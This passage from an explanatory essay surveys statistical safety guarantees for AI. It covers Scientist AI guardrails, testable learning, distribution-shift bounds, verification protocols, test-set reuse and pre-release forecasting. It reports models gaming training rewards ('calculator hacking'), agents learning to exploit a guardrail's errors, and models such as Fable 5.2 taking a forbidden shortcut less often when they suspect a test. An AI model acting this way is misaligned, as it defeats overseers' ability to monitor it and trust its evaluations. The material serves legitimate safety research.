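Another difficulty is getting a system to report what it actually believes, a problem known as *eliciting latent knowledge*. Scientist AI states its hypotheses in ordinary language, so users can ask about them directly. But the verified facts come mostly from mathematics, computing and science, while many important questions concern people and politics. When 80,000 Hours asked whether the system's notion of truth would carry over to these questions, Bengio answered that the likely failure is excessive uncertainty, which a guardrail can treat as a reason to refuse. That failure would be safe, but the system could also confidently misunderstand a question, which would be unsafe and which the paper rules out only by assumption. The paper proposes testing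 the assumption with paraphrases, translations and contradictions, and acknowledges that the network may hold beliefs it can't put into words.

Critics also point out that a harmless predictor can give dangerous advice. Someone who asks how to cure cancer might get a plan that includes building a powerful AI agent. The guardrail is supposed to catch such answers, but people can remove it. Bengio accepts this and argues that international agreements are needed as well.

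Monitoring another AI system is harder for the guardrail, because an agent trained separately could learn which harmful actions the guardrail wrongly approves. A search for such mistakes can find them however rare they are. In LawZero's press release, its head of research and development, Iulian Serban, calls Scientist AI the ideal solution for monitoring frontier systems. Bengio, however, told 80,000 Hours that a completely adversarial contest is hopeless because no guardrail is perfect. In the long term, he proposes training the agent and the guardrail together, so that the agent doesn't learn to exploit the guardrail's errors. The theorem doesn't cover this combined system or adversarial queries.

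The last objections concern usefulness. Some critics argue that a system has to act to learn cause and effect, since observations alone often fit several causal theories. Bengio replies that Q can learn from records of other agents' actions, and that separate software can use its predictions to choose informative experiments. This may work, but the software that chooses experiments is an agent, and the paper leaves the safety of agents built on Q to future work.

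### What would refute the argument

Bengio's team proposes a test of the claim that R_shell is small. Researchers would create many networks from independent random starting points, train many others, and record their losses. They would then search narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors, especially the bands where training tends to end up. Finding many in one band would refute the claim. To check C_bad, the team suggests comparing networks with the same loss to see whether gradients, curvature or other quantities that affect training predict which ones are dangerous. If they do, training may be able to favor the dangerous ones by accident.

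Both tests need a way to recognize a dangerous predictor. The definition of "dangerous" depends on P_n, so testers would have to use a substitute or work in a toy world small enough that they can compute the exact posterior, like the one with 1,024 strings.

The paper acknowledges that such tests can refute a small R_shell but can't establish one. Random networks almost never have a low loss, so obtaining a fair sample from a low-loss band requires special methods, such as those physicists use to count a system's states at a given energy. Even with such a sample, the held-out bound would require about 3 billion networks, none of them dangerous, to support a share of 10^−9, and each network would need its own search for dangerous behavior.

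## Checking the premises, and where the checks stop

Some premises are easier to test than the rarity of dangerous predictors. The proofs for many fast learning algorithms apply only if the inputs follow a particular distribution, such as the normal (Gaussian) one. A user can't tell from the theorem whether real data satisfy this premise. Theorists have therefore built a check into the learning procedure, so that it either rejects the data or gives a guarantee that no longer depends on the premise.

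### A learner that can reject its data

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, pair a learner with a *tester* that examines the data and answers yes or no. The pair must meet two conditions:

- For any distribution of examples, if the tester says yes with probability at least 1/4, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner's error is at most ε above that of the best predictor in the class.
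- If the inputs really follow the assumed distribution, the tester says yes with probability at least 3/4.

Repeating the test can bring the 1/4 and 3/4 as close to 0 and 1 as the user likes. The second condition excludes a tester that always rejects. Theorists call this framework *testable learning*. It still assumes that the examples are i.i.d., but it no longer assumes the shape of their distribution without checking it.

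A tester cannot establish from a finite sample that a distribution is Gaussian. Someone could draw an enormous but finite list of points from a Gaussian, then supply random points from that list. The data would look exactly Gaussian until points started to repeat. For n yes-or-no attributes, a tester can check that all combinations are equally likely, but the number of examples needed is proportional to 2^(n/2)/ε². With 100 attributes and ε = 0.1, that is on the order of 10^17.

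Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's tester checks only the features of a Gaussian that the proof uses. For linear separators, those features are averages of products of coordinates, called *moments*. In a standard Gaussian, for example, x₁ averages 0, x₁² averages 1, x₁x₂ averages 0 and x₁⁴ averages 3. The procedure has three steps:

1. The tester rejects the data if too many examples have a very large coordinate, and otherwise discards the few that do.
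2. It calculates the average of every product of coordinates up to a certain degree, and rejects the data if any average is too far from the Gaussian value.
3. If the data pass, the learner fits a polynomial of limited degree to the labels and uses it to classify new inputs.

A linear separator switches abruptly from no to yes at its boundary. A polynomial can't reproduce this jump, so it approximates the separator poorly near the boundary and very far from it. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that if the moments match, few inputs lie far out in any direction and no thin strip contains many more inputs than it should. For any linear separator, some polynomial is therefore close to it on nearly all inputs, and the learner can find a polynomial that predicts about as well as the best separator.

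In n dimensions, the procedure needs roughly n^(1/ε⁴) examples and similar computing time, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This is polynomial in n for a fixed ε, but with n = 10 and ε = 0.1 it comes to 10^10,000. *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (2022) reduced the exponent to about 1/ε², which gives 10^100 in the same example, still far too many to run in practice. The best known learners with the same guarantee and no tester have a similar running time, so the test adds little to it.

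For other classes, testing is much harder than learning. A known algorithm learns convex sets (shapes without dents or holes) from Gaussian inputs in time roughly n^√n for a fixed ε. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that any tester-learner pair for this task needs time exponential in n. Their proof again uses the long list of Gaussian points. In high dimensions, nearly every point on the list lies outside the smallest convex set containing the others, so a convex set can include any selection of these points and leave out the rest. A learner therefore can't predict the label of a point it hasn't seen, and a tester would need an enormous sample to tell the list from a true Gaussian.

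A user who only wants a limit on a predictor's error can rely on a held-out test. The tester is for users who need to know whether the learner did nearly as well as its class allows, which the error rate alone doesn't show. Suppose the predictor is wrong on 25% of fresh examples. The class may contain a nearly perfect predictor that the learner missed because the inputs weren't Gaussian. Or the inputs may have been Gaussian, with every predictor in the class wrong at least 24% of the time. The tester should reject the data in the first case and accept them in the second, but the held-out test gives the same error rate in both.

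*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) extends the definition to learners that can request labels for inputs of their own choice.

### When the inputs in use are different

Testable learning assumes that training and use have the same distribution. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) removes that assumption. The learner receives labeled training examples and unlabeled inputs from use, then either rejects or accepts and outputs a predictor. With probability at least 1 − δ, if it accepts, the predictor has an error of at most ε in use. If the inputs in use have the same distribution as those in training, the learner must accept with probability at least 1 − δ. A held-out test could not replace this check, because the inputs from use have no labels.

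One of their methods can be illustrated with inputs that are points on a flat chart, where the true boundary is a straight line through the center. Suppose the training data determine the line's direction to within 1.8 degrees either way. The lines that are still possible sweep out two wedges, which together cover 2% of all directions. All these lines give the same answer outside the wedges, so the predictor must be right there. The learner measures what fraction of the new inputs fall inside the wedges. If 2% do, the error in use is at most about 2%, however the other inputs have moved. If 30% do, the learner rejects, even though its predictor might have been right about all of them.

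This approach is efficient in any number of dimensions for boundaries through the center, but it can require exponentially many examples for linear separators in general, so Klivans and colleagues combine it with a comparison of moments. They also prove that every learner of this kind needs far more time than ordinary PAC learning does for convex sets and some other classes.

These results assume that the training inputs follow a known distribution, such as a Gaussian. Methods from testable learning can check this. The guarantee that error is at most ε also assumes that the correct labels follow the same rule in training and in use. This second assumption can't be checked with unlabeled inputs.

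### The term that needs labels from use

Shai Ben-David and colleagues gave the standard bound for distribution shift in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). Let e_S(h) be a predictor's error on the training distribution S and e_T(h) its error on the distribution in use, T. The *divergence* div(S, T) measures how differently predictors in the class H behave on the two distributions. For each pair of predictors in H, take the difference between how often they disagree under S and how often they disagree under T. The divergence is the largest such difference. Then

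e_T(h) ≤ e_S(h) + div(S, T) + λ,

where λ is the smallest value of e_S(h*) + e_T(h*) that any single predictor h* in H can achieve.

The proof compares h with the predictor h* that achieves λ:

1. In use, whenever h is wrong, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So e_T(h) is at most e_T(h*) plus the probability that they disagree under T.
2. That probability is at most div(S, T) higher than the probability that they disagree under S.
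3. Under S, whenever they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree with probability at most e_S(h) + e_S(h*).

The bound is the sum of these terms. With a training error of 1%, a divergence of 3% and a λ of 0.5%, the error in use is at most 4.5%.

A developer can estimate e_S(h) from labeled training data and the divergence from unlabeled inputs, although Klivans and colleagues note that all known algorithms for computing the divergence take exponential time, even for linear separators. But λ also depends on the labels of the inputs seen in use. Suppose new research shows that a drug combination found in 5% of a hospital's prescriptions, long considered safe, is dangerous. The prescriptions haven't changed, so the divergence is zero and tests of the inputs detect no change. But any fixed predictor must disagree with the labels for that combination either before or after the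 discovery, so λ is at least 5%.

Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner of the kind they study can avoid an error proportional to λ. If there are no labels from use, the claim that λ is small is a heuristic premise that someone has to defend with knowledge of the subject. A developer who had enough of those labels could run a held-out test on them instead.

### A weak checker and a strong learner

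The person who wants a guarantee often has far less data than the company that trained the predictor. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021), Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues study whether a *verifier* with few resources can check the claims of a stronger *prover* that it doesn't trust. In this setting, called *interactive PAC verification*, the verifier must accept good predictors and reject bad ones, whatever a dishonest prover tells it.

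The verifier can measure a predictor's own error on fresh examples. It is harder to check that no other predictor in the class is much better, but the prover can help. For example, suppose each predictor calls a drug dose dangerous if it is above some cutoff, and the prover claims that every cutoff is wrong at least 10% of the time. The prover could support this claim by naming two ranges of doses, where dangerous doses in the lower range make up 10% of all examples and safe doses in the higher range make up another 10%. Any cutoff above the lower range misses all of those dangerous doses, and any other cutoff wrongly flags all of those safe ones. The verifier only has to check the two percentages on its own sample, without searching for the best cutoff.

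For a class made up of many such cutoff problems, with VC dimension d, Goldwasser and colleagues show that the verifier needs a number of examples roughly proportional to √d, while learning needs a number proportional to d. They also give a protocol for functions built from a small number of parity rules, in which the prover needs labels for inputs it chooses but the verifier needs only random examples.

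But Goldwasser and colleagues also found a class for which verification takes as many examples as learning, up to a logarithmic factor. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) notes that modern training is too expensive to repeat just to check the result. It develops general tools for verification protocols and applies them to more classes of yes-or-no functions. These classes are still much simpler than large neural networks, and the verifier's own examples have to come from the distribution that matters.

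### Using one test set many times

The held-out bound no longer applies once researchers see a score, change the predictor and test again on the same examples. The correction for testing several predictors, described in the first section, covers only predictors chosen before anyone saw a score.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described a severe case of this in 2015. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and someone submits 1,000 sets of random answers. Each set scores slightly above or below 50% by luck. The person reverses the answers in every set that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote of all the sets. Each set is now right on about 50.4% of the questions, and the vote is right on about 60%. On new questions, the vote is right only half the time. The correction for 1,000 predictors doesn't cover the vote, because the vote isn't one of the original 1,000 and its answers depend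 on their scores.

Image recognition was a natural place to test how much harm reusing test sets does in practice, because researchers had compared models on the same public ones for years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

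Repeated use of the old test sets was probably not the main cause. If it had been, later models should have gained less on the new sets than on the old ones. Instead, each percentage point gained on an old set came with more than one point on the new set. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they selected the ImageNet images that human labelers agreed on most, accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original test.

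In 2020, Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced much of the ImageNet drop to random error in the measure of labelers' agreement that Recht's group had used to match the new images to the old ones. After they corrected for this error, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. In 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues examined more than a hundred Kaggle contests and found little evidence of serious overfitting to the test sets.

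Ordinary reuse has therefore done much less damage than the worst case allows, and less than small differences in how people collected the images. This is less reassuring when an automated search optimizes the test score, which is closer to the case Blum and Hardt described. A partial remedy is to let researchers see scores only through an intermediary that adds a little random noise. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proved in 2015 that this can keep a test set valid for many more rounds of questions.

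### Forecasting behavior before release

Developers can also measure directly how well tests represent use, by predicting a model's failure rates before release and counting the failures afterwards. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this for OpenAI's GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last response and had the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehavior. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

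The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual ones. For GPT-5.4, the largest error was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as in the tools available to the model. Differences between old and new conversations mattered less. With a perfect simulation of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

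These numbers roughly indicate the safety margin such a forecast needs. A developer who predicts one failure in 100,000 responses would have to allow for several times as many failures, and occasionally twenty times as many. The record covers only the kinds of misbehavior the graders looked for, in ordinary chats from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data.

This method doesn't work for rare failures either. Williams and colleagues set about 0.003% as the lowest rate at which they expected to detect a new kind of misbehavior. The held-out formula gives the same figure as the bound from 100,000 conversations without a failure. Bounding the error below one in a million takes 3 million such conversations. At such low rates, the grader's mistakes also matter. If failures occur once in a million responses and the grader wrongly flags one good response in 100,000, it will produce ten false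 alarms for every real failure. Estimating the rate from the network's weights avoids huge samples, but so far only in much simpler settings.

### Systems that recognize tests

More trials don't help if a system behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

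A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, distinguishes awareness of a test from *invariance*, which means behaving the same way whether or not the model believes it is in one. A guarantee based on tests needs only invariance. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 used tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of transcripts, a judge found evidence that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behavior changed or in which direction.

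The change can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested two models in an environment designed to tempt them into a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line to the start of the prompt identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one environment. But if a developer ran 1,000 tests with that line and found a rate of 7%, the usual margin of error would be less than two percentage points, even though the rate without the line would be 34%.

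Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. The models that most often misstated the evaluation's purpose had the largest gaps between evaluation and real use.

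A developer can test invariance by giving a model the same tasks with and without a hint that they are a test. If the model behaves the same way, that hint doesn't matter. But a model that suspects a test in nearly every case will often suspect one without the hint too, so its belief may be the same in both groups of runs. Using real conversations helps by removing many of the clues. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, models suspected a test about as often as they did in real use, and much less often than in traditional evaluations. This approach is harder to apply to situations that developers can't safely let happen, such as a model having a real chance to disable its own oversight.

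### Abstaining and asking for help

A learner that may decline to answer can have a strong guarantee for inputs in any order, even if an opponent chooses them. Suppose a finite class H contains a perfect predictor. The learner keeps every predictor that has been right so far and answers only when they all agree. Otherwise, it asks a person for the correct answer. It never makes a mistake, and it asks at most |H| − 1 times, because each question removes at least one predictor. Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh built a general theory of such learners in 2008, under the name "knows what it knows".

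For a class of 2^20 predictors, the cautious learner may need to ask more than a million questions, while the majority-vote learner in the earlier section on premises makes at most 20 mistakes. Asking that many questions may be justified for a system that could fail irrecoverably.

Another approach, *PQ learning*, gives the learner labeled training data and unlabeled inputs from deployment. It outputs a predictor and a region in which to trust it. The predictor must rarely be wrong on deployment inputs inside the region, and inputs like those in training must rarely fall outside it. Klivans and colleagues explain that earlier work proved this possible for any class that can be learned agnostically under every distribution. Doing this efficiently is hard, because an efficient method even for simple "A and not B" rules would also give an efficient PAC learner for DNF rules, a famously hard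 problem.

The guarantee doesn't limit how often the predictor abstains in use. If every new prescription involves an unfamiliar drug, the predictor may abstain on all of them, and the hospital's pharmacists would have to check them as they did before.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell study a system that can ask a mentor what to do and whose every action carries some chance of irreversible disaster. They prove that in general, any algorithm either keeps asking at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. If the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that is learnable online, and what is learned in one situation applies to similar ones, their algorithm can ask less and less often while doing almost as well as the mentor.

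These results require a reliable source of answers and a hypothesis class that contains the right rule. They address failures caused by not knowing what to do. They don't cover a system that can identify the right action but takes another when it predicts that nobody is testing it, because that system has no reason to request an answer.

### What would refute a heuristic guarantee

Showing that a premise is false removes support for a guarantee, but the conclusion may still be true. The networks Pakman and colleagues trained, for example, weren't typical solutions but did better than typical ones. If someone had argued that the networks' error was at most 30% by assuming they were typical solutions, the argument would have failed, even though the error might well have been below 30%. They would then need another argument or a direct test.

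Refuting the conclusion requires evidence about the error itself, on the distribution that the claim specifies. Suppose a predictor is claimed to err on at most 0.1% of inputs, but it makes 25 mistakes on 10,000 fresh ones. If the claim were true, the predictor would average at most 10 mistakes and would make 25 or more only about once in 20,000 such tests. Its error is therefore almost certainly above 0.1%.

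Whether a bad predictor refutes the guarantee depends on δ. If δ is 5% and refers to training runs, up to one run in twenty may produce a bad predictor, so a single one is weak evidence against the guarantee. Three bad predictors from three independent runs would be strong evidence, since the chance of that is at most one in 8,000 if the guarantee holds. If δ is one in a million, a single bad predictor makes the guarantee very hard to believe.

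A failure found by deliberate search doesn't show how often failures occur in ordinary use. If a tester tries millions of unusual prompts until one makes a chatbot give dangerous instructions, this refutes the claim that the chatbot never gives them. It doesn't refute the claim that at most one ordinary query in a million produces them, because the tester's prompts don't come from the distribution of ordinary queries. The failure still matters if users will also search for such prompts, because the claim is then about the wrong distribution.

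One can also refute an argument for low error without examining the predictor, by applying the same argument to a case where the error is known. For example, Zhang and colleagues' experiment with random labels refutes any such argument that relies only on a network's architecture and its perfect fit to the training data.

A failed attempt to refute a guarantee supports it only to the extent that the attempt could have succeeded. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make a related criticism of *safety cases* for advanced AI, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. In their view, too many developers argue, in effect, only that they tested the finished system and found no problems. They contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not just because the planes didn't crash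 in tests. They also want a safety case to stay open to revision until the system is retired, so that a premise becoming false after release leads to a new assessment.

These checks work only if the person making the claim can't change it after seeing the result. Otherwise, they can always explain away a failure by saying that the inputs were unusual or the grader was too strict. Williams and colleagues reduced this risk by fixing their GPT-5.4 predictions and scoring rules before they looked at the production data. One of their hypotheses was that simulation would predict rates of misbehavior better than assuming they would stay the same as the previous model's. Simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but not on the average score, and they reported that the hypothesis was not supported.
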